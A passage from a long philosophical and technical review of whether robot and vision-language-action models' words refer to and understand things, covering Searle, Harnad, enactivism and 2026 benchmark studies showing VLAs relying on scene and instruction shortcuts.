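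The best evidence comes from looking inside a model. Othello-GPT learned only to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello, without being told the rules or shown a board. Researchers nevertheless found patterns in the network corresponding to whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed the pattern for a square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. The network was evidently using these patterns for the information they carried about the board, and training had kept them because they helped it predict legal moves.

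Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude, more tentatively, that pretraining alone can sometimes meet both conditions. They limit this to domains where the text follows strict enough rules, and most conversation is much less rule-bound than Othello.

### Why a body isn't enough

If a text-only model can meet both conditions, a body isn't necessary for reference. To show that a body isn't sufficient either, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person senses and every movement the person makes. Millions of people wear one from birth, and engineers train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds from what came before.

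Suppose a network learned to predict recordings of what other people saw, heard and did. It would connect "football" to countless kicks, sounds and sights, giving it as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could want. But like a language model, it would be learning to predict records of other people's lives. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that rich connections between words, senses and movements don't guarantee reference. A vision-language-action model (VLA) trained on recordings of people steering robots is a modest version of this network.

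They are more favourable to VLAs in their 2026 post. They write that training links perception, action and success in systems such as Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. In their view, training keeps at least some internal states because they help the robot bring about particular results in the world. This describes some VLAs better than others, because the systems the post groups together are trained in different ways.

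### What the training rewards

SayCan, a Google system from 2022, uses a language model to break an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps, which a separate controller carries out. Nobody trained the language model further on the results, so it would not change even if the robot dropped every apple. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's words refer to.

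PVAE-BERT is a harder case. Its binding loss resembles the training of CLIP, which learns to give matching images and captions similar embeddings and mismatched ones different embeddings. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this training gives CLIP's states any function concerning the world, because CLIP only has to pair the right items to succeed. The binding loss would fail to ground "red" for the same reason.

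But PVAE-BERT also had to reproduce the arm's joint angles, which depended on where the correct cube stood. An internal state that helped it find the red cube would reduce its error, so training would tend to preserve that state. This resembles Othello-GPT, and two cubes on a table are an even simpler world than a board game. If we accept the tentative argument about pretraining, "red" may have come to refer in that small world; otherwise, we would probably reach the same verdict as for CLIP.

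In either case, it made no difference to the training whether PVAE-BERT could actually move a cube. The same is true of any robot that only copies demonstrations. A simple version of the loss is

$$L_{\text{copy}} = \sum_t \lVert a_t - a_t^{\text{rec}} \rVert^2$$

where $a_t$ is the movement that the model produces at time $t$ and $a_t^{\text{rec}}$ is the recorded one. The formula contains nothing about what happened to the cup. If the person steering the robot had knocked it over, training would reward the model for making the same movement. The model's states are therefore selected for reproducing what the person did, whatever the result.

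Most demonstrations succeed, and engineers can discard the ones that fail. Training a model to copy the rest will often favour the same states that rewarding success would have favoured, such as states that track the position of the cup. Human judgement connects this training to success, much as it connects preference tuning to truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that training RT-2 and OpenVLA selects states for improving performance on physical tasks, although both systems learned by copying. The selection condition is therefore arguably met, but less directly than they suggest.

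When a system is trained on success, the outcomes of its actions affect what it learns. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an agent that Felix Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual 3D room. As the agent explored the room and looked at unfamiliar objects, it received sentences such as "This is a dax". The researchers then moved everything around, told it to "pick up a dax" and rewarded it for picking up the right object. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's words refer, at least to objects in the virtual world.

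In November 2025, Physical Intelligence announced π\*0.6, a large vision-language-action model trained partly on the outcomes of its actions. The model learns from demonstrations, people's corrections and its own attempts at tasks such as making espresso. People mark whether each attempt succeeded, and a second network learns to estimate how many steps remain before the task is done.

Suppose this network predicts 40 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 25. The robot has done five steps better than predicted. If the cup had slipped and the prediction had risen to 50, the robot would have done 20 steps worse. The VLA learns to reproduce movements along with labels marking them as good or bad, and engineers then prompt it to produce the good ones. It is still copying movements, but the labels depend on what happened to the cup. Training can therefore favour a state that distinguishes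 a firm grip from a slipping one, even if the arm moves in almost the same way.

This is a better case for the selection condition, but it may not help ground the words. A robot that practises making espresso under one unchanging instruction could learn a lot about cups and grips without using the word "espresso". Hill's agent had to use the word, because picking up the same object was correct under one instruction and wrong under another. Training can ground a word through success only if it includes situations in which success depends on that word.

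### Whose standard of success?

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that selection by human judges gives a model only a borrowed connection to the world, and that the grounding remains in the judges. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, so the animal that represents the fly also suffers from the mistake. In preference tuning, a person with experience of the world approves or disapproves of an answer, and the model receives only a signal to produce more or less text of that kind.

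Training would also reward false answers if the judges mistakenly believed them, so a state's function might be to track what judges will approve of, and only incidentally what is true.

The best reply is that a standard can come from someone else and still be about the world. Breeders decided which pointer dogs would reproduce, but a pointer that freezes at the scent of a partridge is responding to the bird, not to the breeder's approval. The comparison is imperfect because a dog also has needs of its own. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's categories may be partly or wholly "alien" to ours. For example, a robot's state for "cup" might represent anything the robot can lift by a handle.

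Another of Cojocariu's examples favours training on success over training on text. Settlers on Mars bring a language model trained on text from Earth. It recommends stepping outside for fresh air, and will keep doing so until people have written enough about Mars to retrain it. A robot that practised there and learned from the results could adapt its movements to the weaker gravity before anyone wrote about it. Cojocariu would still deny that the robot's words were grounded, because grounding, on this view, requires a history of encounters that matter to the one who has them, and the robot has nothing at stake when it drops a cup.

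Wojciech Kryszak, a reader commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, raises the opposite worry, that their conditions are too easy to meet. A cruise control compares the car's speed with a target and adjusts the engine to reduce the difference. Engineers tune it until it works, so they too select its internal states for guiding successful behaviour. The automatic door also seems to qualify, since its designers chose a photoelectric cell for the information it carries about people approaching.

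Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they already hold that simple systems can have meaningful states without having minds. They could add that calling the cruise control's signal a representation explains nothing that a wiring diagram doesn't, whereas knowing what a state in Othello-GPT represents lets researchers predict what will happen when they change it. But this only shows that the description is more useful to researchers in Othello-GPT's case, and intrinsic meaning was supposed to be independent of any interpreter. Excluding the cruise control would take another condition. Requiring that the outcome matter to the system would exclude it, but would probably exclude today's robots too.

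## The case that grounding does not amount to understanding

A robot might pick up the right cup every time, and its word "cup" might refer to cups, without the robot understanding the word. Searle thinks cameras and motors add nothing to a program's understanding, while Harnad thinks they are essential, though perhaps not enough. Other theorists think the robot would also need to be something for which events can be good or bad.

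### The man inside the robot

In 1980, some of Searle's critics at Yale suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could walk about and hammer nails. They thought such a robot would genuinely understand. Searle answered by moving his Chinese room into the robot, where he sits and follows his English rules as before. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. He can't see what is in front of the camera, and he doesn't intend to move the robot's arms. He is still only matching shapes, so he concludes the robot has no thoughts about anything.

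Searle grants that if a robot behaved very much like a person and we knew nothing more about it, we couldn't resist crediting it with a mind. But he argues that if we then found a man inside it shuffling symbols he couldn't read, we would consider the robot an ingenious dummy.

Harnad (1991) thinks the man inside the robot does only part of the robot's work. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, he asks what Searle would have to do to take over a robot that sees. The robot's sensors turn patterns of light into some other form, such as symbols. If Searle receives only those symbols, he isn't doing everything the robot does, so his failure to see proves nothing about the whole robot. If he also does the sensors' job by looking at the objects himself, he sees them.

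Normally, we can't check whether another being has a mind, because we would have to become that being. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, calls Searle's method in the original Chinese room a "periscope" because it gets around this barrier in one special case. If a mental state is nothing but a program running, Searle can get into that state by running the program himself. The periscope doesn't work for sensing, which isn't a matter of following rules. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, similarly points out that a computer simulation of a furnace can't heat a real house.

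This defence blocks Searle's argument without showing that the robot understands anything. A furnace is also more than a program, and nobody thinks it understands. In *The Failures of Computationalism*, Searle (1993) objects that Harnad added sensors because a man in a room couldn't imitate them, not because Harnad had found out how brains produce understanding. Harnad replied that a robot needs sensors to do what people do, and that a large part of the nervous system is devoted to sensing and moving. That is a good reason to include sensors, but Searle could accept it and still deny that human-like behaviour is enough for understanding.

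### Where sensing ends in a robot

PVAE-BERT's robot was simulated, so no light fell on a sensor. Searle could compute the images and joint angles with pencil and paper, so Harnad's reply does not exempt PVAE-BERT from Searle's argument.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) on a real robot does have sensors, but we can separate them from the network:

| Part of the robot | What it does | Could a person do it just by following rules? |
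|---|---|---|
| Camera and joint sensors | Turn light and joint positions into numbers | No |
| Network | Turns those numbers and the instruction into new numbers | Yes, in principle |
| Motors | Turn the new numbers into movement | No |

Searle could carry out RT-2's computation by hand only in principle. Producing one token takes roughly 55 billion multiplications, one for each parameter, so at one multiplication a second he would need more than 1,700 years. Harnad doesn't accept slowness as an objection, though, because it doesn't change what kind of process Searle is carrying out.

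The robot's words are all in the middle row. The embedding of "cup" and its links to images and movements are numbers that Searle could calculate without seeing a cup. The model is a neural network, but Searle points out that the Chinese room argument still applies to a network defined by its computations, because any general-purpose computer can run it.

Boyle (1993), in *Transduction and Degree of Grounding*, raised this problem for a computer with a camera. A digitised picture resembles the object in front of the lens, but Boyle argues that a conventional program makes no use of the resemblance. The program matches patterns against its rules, and any other code would work as well if the rules were written for it, so the grounding doesn't go "all the way through".

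This criticism fits a network less well than it fits a program with explicit rules. Similar pictures give the network similar numbers, and it tends to respond to them in similar ways, so the resemblance affects its behavior. But the same would be true if Searle did the calculations with a pencil, and he still wouldn't see anything.

Harnad told Boyle that a robot that passed T3, his version of the Turing test for a robot over a lifetime, would be good enough for him. He said experiments would have to show how much of its processing was symbol manipulation. In his 2012 paper, Harnad says he can't tell whether a T3 robot could consist of sensors and motors around a purely computational core. He doubts it, because he thinks most of what the brain does is sensorimotor "through and through". VLAs have the design he doubts would work. They are still far from passing T3, so they don't refute him,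 but their progress makes his doubt less persuasive.

Meaning may not be lost when light is converted to numbers. In *Grounding Analog Computers*, a commentary on Harnad, Bruce MacLennan argues that states acquire intrinsic meaning through their relation to the physical environment, whether they vary continuously or in steps. Most of the brain also receives converted signals, because the eye turns light into nerve impulses, so if receiving such signals ruled out understanding, it would rule out human understanding too.

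Searle would agree that conversion isn't the problem. He thinks brains produce understanding through specific causal powers, which some other material might share. He can't yet say what those powers are, so we can't use his view to check whether a particular robot has them.

### What it feels like to mean something

In his 2003 encyclopedia article on symbol grounding, Harnad names grounding and consciousness as two properties that distinguish words in a head from words on a page. He thinks grounding is necessary for meaning but perhaps not sufficient. Even a fully grounded robot that passed T3 could be what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves like a person but feels nothing.

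Feeling matters to the argument because the Chinese room already depends on it. Searle gives perfect answers in Chinese, so he can't tell from his behaviour that he doesn't understand the language. He can tell because he has no idea what he is saying and knows what understanding English feels like.

A critic could reply that Searle understands Chinese unconsciously. In his 2001 paper, Harnad accepts that people can know things unconsciously, as when your fingers dial a phone number you can't recall. But he compares exchanging letters for a lifetime without any idea what they meant to sleepwalking, and he doesn't think we would call it understanding a language.

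Harnad went further in his 1993 response to Searle, writing that only minds have meaningful states and that these states get their meaning entirely from what it is like to be in them. He wondered whether grounding would give a robot meaning of its own, or only a stronger version of the meaning that words in a book have.

In 1990, Harnad wanted symbols whose meaning didn't depend on an outside interpreter. A robot could presumably have those without feeling anything, so if meaning also has to be felt, solving the symbol grounding problem would give the robot only part of it.

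Harnad accepts this consequence. In *Unfelt Grounding* (2018), he replies to John Campbell, who had argued that we can't discuss grounding separately from conscious experience. Campbell thought that someone who had never experienced colours wouldn't know what colour words were about, even if some unconscious process enabled them to use the words correctly. Harnad answers that this assumes people need feeling to do what they do, though nobody has explained why they need it. He separates grounding from feeling so that an explanation of grounding isn't mistaken for an explanation of feeling.

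Harnad also distinguishes being hurt from saying "That hurt" and meaning it. Both feel like something, and he thinks the feeling of meaning the words makes them meant, not just grounded. It is less clear that every meaningful sentence comes with such a feeling. In a quick conversation, you may notice nothing except the conversation itself, yet you mean what you say. Harnad could reply that hearing a language you know feels different from hearing one you don't. That supports a connection between feeling and understanding, but it doesn't show that the meaning comes from the feeling.

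### What a T3 robot would show

T3 can't detect feeling, because it tests only what a robot can do. In his 1991 paper, Harnad contrasts minds with unobservable things in physics, such as quarks. Physicists accept quarks because their theories would fail without them, but a complete explanation of a robot's behavior would work equally well whether or not the robot felt anything.

In his dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad imagines an all-knowing deity telling us that a T3 robot does feel. Even then, we wouldn't know how or why it feels, because the ability to act like a person would seem to be enough to pass the test.

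We can't observe other people's feelings either. Harnad argues that we judge one another by behaviour, so we would have no grounds for denying a T3 robot the same benefit of the doubt. He describes a stricter test that also compares the candidate with a human brain, down to its neurons and molecules, but guesses that nobody will need it. He doubts that a robot without feelings could pass T3, although he admits in *Unfelt Grounding* that he can't explain why.

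In *What It Feels Like To Hear Voices* (2008), Harnad remembers the psychologist Julian Jaynes as a humane man who would never kick a dog, and asks whether Jaynes would have kicked a robot that could pass T3.

### Robots with something to lose

Some researchers think robots lack a life of their own. Incao, Mazzola and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs*, argue that a language model gains no meaning by moving a robot's body like a puppet. They imagine showing someone an Aramaic word together with the object it names. If the object is completely unfamiliar to that person, they say, it is just another symbol.

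That seems too strong, since people often learn the names of unfamiliar objects. But they can usually pick the object up, try it out and relate it to things they already know, which is close to what Incao and colleagues have in mind when they call for robots with an active body, experience that builds up over time, and social skills. They describe experience as more than stored data, since it depends on an individual's goals and feelings, which influence what the individual notices and remembers.

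Supporters of the *enactive* tradition trace the need for goals to something more basic. They think that things matter to an organism because it has to keep itself alive. Sugar is food for a bacterium because the bacterium needs energy to go on existing. As Müller summarises the view of Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues, robots have no desires because they don't have a life, and in particular a precarious one. Engineers can program a robot to recharge its battery, but if the battery runs flat, the robot stays in one piece and works again when someone plugs it in, whereas an animal that starves dies and decays.

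Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke turned this into two design requirements in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2009). The system must produce and maintain itself, and it must regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay viable. A VLA doesn't meet the first requirement, because picking up cups does nothing to produce or maintain its motors or its network.

Di Paolo had come closer to the second in a simulation published in 2000. The simulated robot moved towards lights, and its connections changed whenever the activity of its artificial neurons left a certain range. When Di Paolo swapped the robot's left and right light sensors, it at first moved away from the lights, but it later recovered and approached them. Its internal regulation had helped it adapt to a change it had never encountered. Still, the robot had no life that depended on keeping its neurons within the range, so nothing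 bad would have happened to it if they had stayed outside.

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, holds that a system must be able to detect its own errors in order to represent anything. On the account of reference that Coelho Mollo and Millière defend, a state misrepresents when it fails to do what training selected it to do. An outsider who knew the training history could detect that failure, but the robot has no access to that history. Bickhard thinks representation begins with anticipating what an action will lead to, because the system can then find out if it was wrong.

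To understand what it is doing, a robot reaching for a cup would have to expect contact and a certain weight. If its hand closed on nothing, the mismatch would have to change what it did next. A vision-language-action model trained to copy demonstrations doesn't need these expectations. It can produce its next movement from the next camera image, and even succeed on a second attempt, without registering that the first one failed.

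Other systems have part of what Bickhard requires. The network that learned to stack blocks in Okinawa predicts both images and joint angles, so comparing its predicted images with the real ones could reveal a mistake. In π\*0.6, a second network detects when an attempt is going badly, although it learned to do so from people's judgments. Bickhard's full theory is harder to satisfy because he traces the difference between success and failure to what helps a system keep itself going, which brings him close to the enactive view.

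In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed a kind of robot that engineers might be able to build. It would have a version of homeostasis, the regulation by which living things keep conditions such as body temperature within safe limits, so that it might come to care about what it does. Man and Damasio suggest soft materials containing many sensors, which could register a cut or harmful pressure as a change in the robot's own condition. The robot would then have to act to keep this condition within its limits. For such a robot, "hot" could be linked to damage to its own skin as well as to the look of a stove.

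A robot like this could damage itself, so in that sense it would have something to lose, but it is less obvious that it would care. A phone that slows down when it overheats also regulates its own condition, and we don't usually suppose that it minds the heat. Man and Damasio hope for equivalents of feeling, but showing that a robot protects itself wouldn't establish that it had them.

### Life, feeling and reference

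Someone who thinks that words can refer without a body could accept most of this but say that it concerns understanding rather than reference. A robot might need feelings to understand the word "cup" but not for the word to refer to cups. Harnad's own vocabulary allows this distinction. In his dialogue with ChatGPT, he says that a word such as "cat" has a referent, but only a whole statement, such as "the cat is on the mat", has a meaning. A robot's "cup" could then refer to cups even if the robot meant nothing by "the cup is on the table".

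Bickhard wouldn't accept this compromise. He thinks a system that can't detect its own errors has no representations, so nothing inside it can refer to anything. His disagreement with Coelho Mollo and Millière is therefore about reference, and it doesn't depend on whether robots are conscious.

Di Paolo's enactive criticism is that robots have the wrong functional organisation. Müller lists it under his easier problem, about what meaning enables people to do, rather than the hard one about experience, so the enactive demand isn't simply about consciousness either.

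But Müller also points out that plants and single-celled organisms have goals without having any semantics, so having something to lose can't be enough for meaning. It also may not help with many particular words. A robot that had to protect its skin would have a reason to distinguish hot things from cold ones, but it's hard to see how that would help much with the meaning of "triangle" or "Tuesday". People do use such words in pursuing things they care about, so supporters of the enactive view could try to connect the words to a stake indirectly, but they would have to explain that connection as well as the stake itself.

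Tests of a robot's behavior also can't show that it feels anything, because by Harnad's own account a robot that felt nothing could behave the same way. Engineers can test whether a robot predicts the results of its actions and corrects its mistakes. They can also give two robots the same language model, make only one regulate its own condition, and compare how well they handle new objects and instructions. If the self-regulating robot did better, that would be a good reason to build more like it, but it might still feel nothing.

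Searle doesn't think this should hold up the study of the mind. He argues that scientists can start from the fact that people think and rocks don't, just as physicists don't wait for proof that the external world exists. That works well for people and rocks, but we don't already agree on whether a robot thinks if it can talk about a cup and hand it to you.

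## Whether robots follow an instruction's meaning or a learned association

Researchers can test the complaint that a robot's words are only unreliably linked to things. A good test uses only movements the robot has practised and changes only which word goes with which place, so a mistake is much more likely to come from how the model uses the instruction and the images. If researchers just moved the cup to the other side of the plate, the robot might fail because it never learned to reach that far, which would be little evidence about its words.

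### When "red" means "down"

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (April 2026) introduced BeTTER, a set of simulated tasks built on this principle. In a coffee-making task, the robot has to grasp one of two objects, which the instruction identifies by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). The robot had trained with all the objects and locations, but its training recordings paired "red" with a downward movement. The test combined layouts and instructions in new ways, so the red object was now at the top.

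The table shows how often three vision-language-action models (VLAs) grasped the correct object:

| Model | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

GR00T-N1.6, an NVIDIA model, did far worse than chance at choosing objects by colour. A model that ignored the instruction would go to the same object for "red" and for "blue", so its two scores would add up to about 100%. GR00T-N1.6's add up to 10%, so the colour word had a strong and consistent effect on the arm. The researchers conclude that "red" had come to trigger a downward movement, regardless of the colour of the object there.

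Being-H0.5 mostly grasped the upper object regardless of the instruction. π0.5 scored close to chance and often stopped before grasping anything. The researchers suspect that the word "red" led π0.5 to reach down while the image led it to reach up, and that the two effects cancelled out. All the scores are multiples of 5%, so each may come from as few as 20 trials, and the differences among π0.5's scores could be luck.

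In the training recordings, the red object was also the lower one, so GR00T-N1.6 could pick the right object by either colour or position. A person would have relied on already knowing what red looks like. GR00T-N1.6 started from a model pretrained on images and text, which could presumably recognise red too, but fine-tuning didn't make it use that ability here.

Another BeTTER task shows the same problem with sequences. The models learned to pack a burger and then fries, and a burger and then a drink. When instructed to pack fries and then a drink, they succeeded in 5%, 15% and 0% of trials, in the order of the table. They tended to start with the burger, as every training sequence had.

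The problem also occurs with a real robot arm, not only in simulators. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 recordings of an arm putting fruit into a basket. When they moved a piece of fruit to a new position, the arm tried to grasp at a position learned in training.

### How an instruction becomes redundant

A robot can learn to do without its instructions if the scene gives the task away. Engineers usually record one task many times in one setting, so a model may see a cabinet only when the task is to open it. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express the consequence as an inequality:

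$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $a$ the action and $v$ what the cameras show. The left side measures how much information the instruction and the action share once the scene is known, and the right side measures how uncertain the instruction still is at that point. If every scene has only one task, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too, and a model can ignore the words without doing worse. If a scene has ten equally common tasks, the right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

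To see how much this matters, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA without showing it any instructions. They tested it on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and on the four parts of LIBERO, a widely used set of tasks for a simulated arm.

| Test | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
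| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

Leaving out the instructions noticeably lowered scores only on LIBERO Goal. Its ten tasks share one scene, so the scene doesn't reveal which one to do. A model that had learned all ten and picked one at random would succeed about 10% of the time. A high score on the other tests is almost no evidence that a model follows language.

The version without instructions also failed almost completely in a simulator that looked unlike its training scenes. But both results come from a model that was never given words. They show that a model can score well without words, but one trained with words might still use them.

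Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested that possibility by running trained models without the instruction. On LIBERO, π0.5's success rate fell from 96.9% to 51.7%, and that of OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 69.1%. π0 fell much further, from 94.2% to 18.5%. So the models used their instructions, but to very different degrees.

Then the researchers gave the models new instructions in familiar scenes. Each task was feasible, but the models hadn't been fine-tuned on it in that scene. π0.5 touched the object named in the instruction in 30.8% of trials, and the object from the scene's usual task in 65.6%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 4.7% and 83.6%. When the researchers removed the usual object in one set of tasks, the average rate at which three models touched the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%.

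Fang and colleagues tried to correct this by strengthening the instruction's influence. Their method computes a movement with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

With ω = 1, this is the model's ordinary movement, and a larger ω gives the words more weight. The method raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%, with no further training. But it only helps if the words move the arm in the right direction. In the coffee task, amplifying the effect of "red" would presumably have made GR00T-N1.6 send the arm down even more firmly.

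### Reaching for the place where the butter used to be

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of error in π0.5 and traced it inside the model. They used five LIBERO tasks in which the arm has to put a grocery item, such as butter or a can of soup, into a basket. To identify the arm's target, they recorded where the gripper first closed.

In one test, the requested item and another item swapped places while the instruction stayed the same. Five of the six vision-language-action models closed the gripper at the requested item's old place in 796 of 800 attempts, and never on the item. The sixth, π0.5, went to the old place in 121 of 200 attempts but closed on the moved item in 42.

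This test can't show what sent the arm to the old place. It might have been the familiar scene, or it might have been the word "butter". A second test separates the two by leaving the scene alone and asking for a different item in it. The researchers chose scenes in which the newly requested item was not where it had stood in its own training task, so the arm could go to three different places:

| Model | Place of the scene's usual task | Place where the requested item stood in training | The requested item |
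|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 167 of 200 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 3 of 200 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 of 200 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 36 of 200 | 157 | 2 |

When the instruction changed, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly repeated their usual actions in that scene, which Zhang and colleagues call a *scene shortcut*. The three π models changed their actions but went to where the item had been in training, which is an *instruction shortcut*.

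A simple check of whether the instruction affects the robot's behavior would miss the instruction shortcut. π0 responded to the new instruction in almost every attempt but never reached the item it was asked for. It seems to have associated the word "butter" with a location rather than with the object.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

π0.5 differed from the others in sometimes reaching an item that had moved. Zhang and colleagues looked for the reason in its *attention*, the mechanism by which each token in the network draws information from other tokens. The tokens for an item's name drew about 6.4 times as much from the part of the image showing the moved item as from an average part. When the researchers named a different item, the figure for the same part of the image fell to 1.3. In π0, even the correct name drew less from the item than from an average part of the image.

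So π0.5 had some information about where the named item was, but its arm usually went to the old place. Either the information had no effect on the arm, or something else overrode it.

The words of an instruction can affect π0.5's movements by two routes. In the first, information can pass from the instruction to the image tokens, and then to the tokens that produce the movement. This route can combine a word such as "butter" with what the camera shows. In the second, information can pass directly from the instruction to the movement tokens.

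The researchers cut each route by blocking information from one group of tokens to another, without changing the camera images or the instruction. They also checked that each cut worked. For example, with the direct route cut, replacing the contents of the instruction tokens did not change the movement at all.

For this comparison, they used a stricter count that left out grasps from two of the five tasks. In those two, the swap had put the item where other tasks had taught the arm to go, so a grasp there might have been a coincidence. That left 29 successful reaches in 200 attempts with no cut.

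| Condition | Reached the moved item | Closed at the old place |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | 29 of 200 | 119 |
| Route through the image cut | 0 of 200 | 112 |
| Direct route cut | 64 of 200 | 61 |
| Both routes cut | 4 of 200 | 86 |

With the route through the image cut, π0.5 made no successful reaches, so it must have been using that route to find moved items. The direct route must have been interfering, since cutting it more than doubled the successes. The number of completed tasks, including the two ambiguous ones, rose from 15 to 81.

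Another experiment shows more clearly that the direct route from the instruction to the movement tokens carries a location. In a task about orange juice, the researchers prevented the image tokens from reading any instruction and gave the movement tokens the instruction for a different item. The arm went to that item's old location in all 50 attempts. When the movement tokens couldn't read any instruction either, the arm went there in 30.

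When the groceries were in their usual places, cutting the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the right item in 199 of 200 attempts. In a repeat with 250 attempts, it succeeded in 249 with the direct route cut and in 213 with the route through the image cut. Either route is usually enough on its own in a familiar scene, because finding the butter and going to the butter's usual place require the same movement. Training therefore did little to favour either route, and π0.5 learned both.

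This makes it hard to say that π0.5 follows only the meaning of "butter" or only a learned association. The word has one effect that depends on where the butter is now and another that depends on where it was during training. When the butter is moved from its training position, the two effects conflict, and the second is usually stronger.

A wrong reach doesn't prove that a model lacks a working link. π0 and π0.5 both tended to go to the old place, and it would be hard to tell from the robot arms' movements alone whether a model lacked the link or had one that something else was suppressing. Cutting only the direct route in π0 didn't produce a single reach to a moved item, so its movements gave no sign of a suppressed link.

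The cuts don't separate the routes perfectly. The instruction tokens already contain information from the image, so even the direct route carries some of it, and the image tokens may contain some information about old places. After the direct cut, the arm still went to the old place in 61 attempts. The experiments also cover only two models and one type of arm, all in simulation.

### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

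Zhang and colleagues turned the two cuts into a correction. In each round of refining random numbers into a movement, π0.5 computes a velocity, $v$, which determines how the numbers change. The correction computes it three times: normally, with the image route cut ($v_{\text{no image}}$) and with the direct route cut ($v_{\text{no direct}}$). It then combines them:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + 5\,(v - v_{\text{no image}}) - (v - v_{\text{no direct}})$$

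The first bracket is the image route's contribution, and the second is the direct route's. The correction adds five times the first bracket and removes the second. For the image route, the researchers block only the main camera's access to the names of objects, because that is where they had found the useful information.

Suppose positive values move the robot's hand towards the butter and negative values move it towards the place where the butter used to be.

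- Normally, the velocity is −2, so the hand goes to the old place.
- With the image route cut, it is −3. The image route therefore contributes +1.
- With the direct route cut, it is +0.5. The direct route therefore contributes −2.5.

The corrected velocity is −2 + 5 + 2.5 = 5.5, and the hand goes to the butter.

In the same example, the earlier method, which strengthens the whole instruction, can backfire. If the two effects simply add up, the instruction as a whole contributes −1.5. Strengthening that contribution by half changes the velocity from −2 to −2.75, so the hand moves toward the old place even faster. Something similar happened when Zhang and colleagues tested the earlier method on π0.5. The robot reached a moved can of soup in 5 of 50 attempts, down from 21. Most of the time, the gripper closed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place.

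The new correction did much better:

| Test | π0.5 | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Moved groceries: reached | 22.0% | 52.6% |
| Moved groceries: task completed | 16.6% | 40.8% |
| All tests with moved objects: reached | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| All tests with moved objects: task completed | 31.7% | 44.7% |
| New request in a familiar scene: reached | 44.6% | 50.4% |
| Original tasks: completed | 96.7% | 95.2% |

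The researchers chose the strength of the correction using some of the same tasks, which could have inflated the results. But the rate of successful reaches for moved groceries also rose on attempts not used for that choice, from 18.2% to 42.5%.

The correction raised the number of successful reaches for milk from 0 to 46 out of 50. It involves no retraining and doesn't give the model the objects' locations, so π0.5 must already have been able to find many of the items it had failed to reach.

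The correction can't create a link between a name and an object if the model doesn't already have one. The name "BBQ sauce" didn't draw π0.5's attention to the sauce more than other names did, and the correction produced no extra reaches for it in the swapped scenes. In π0, the correction produced 6 reaches in 500 attempts.

### Training in scenes where the words matter

If robots ignore instructions because each scene has only one task, training them in scenes with many possible tasks might solve the problem. Guo, Xie and colleagues tried this in *RoboFollow* (September 2026). Their training data covered 75 tasks in only six types of scene, so the robot usually needed the instruction to identify the task. Knowing the type of scene left an average of 3.8 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with 0.9 bits in LIBERO.

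Researchers fine-tuned nine models and scored how often each one chose the right target, even if it then failed to grasp it. In a scene about spatial relations, such as "to the left of", π0.5 scored 99.1% with familiar layouts and 45.5% after the researchers swapped objects. π0 fell from 98.2% to zero. In a scene about colour, size and shape, π0.5 scored 100% on familiar instructions and 32.4% on new combinations of familiar words.

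The models did use the instructions. Averaged over all scenes and difficulty levels, π0.5 scored 55.7% with instructions and 12.3% with an empty one. When a scene has 16 possible tasks, a model can't use the shortcut of guessing the task from the scene, but it can still use the shortcut of treating each instruction as a label for one memorised movement. That would explain why π0 did so well until the objects moved. To discourage both shortcuts, the training data would probably have to vary the positions of objects independently of the instructions.

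The RoboFollow researchers also tried several remedies, including stronger language models, extra training on questions about images, and Lian and colleagues' training method. None closed the performance gap between familiar and changed scenes.

More recent models still have trouble with a related test. *RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) starts a robot from the same state each time and varies only the instruction. The robot might have to press switches in a particular order, open a laptop to a certain angle, or carry a bottle round the left side of a divider. A robot that uses the wrong arm or the wrong side can still put the bottle in the right place, so the researchers score completing the task separately from completing it as instructed.

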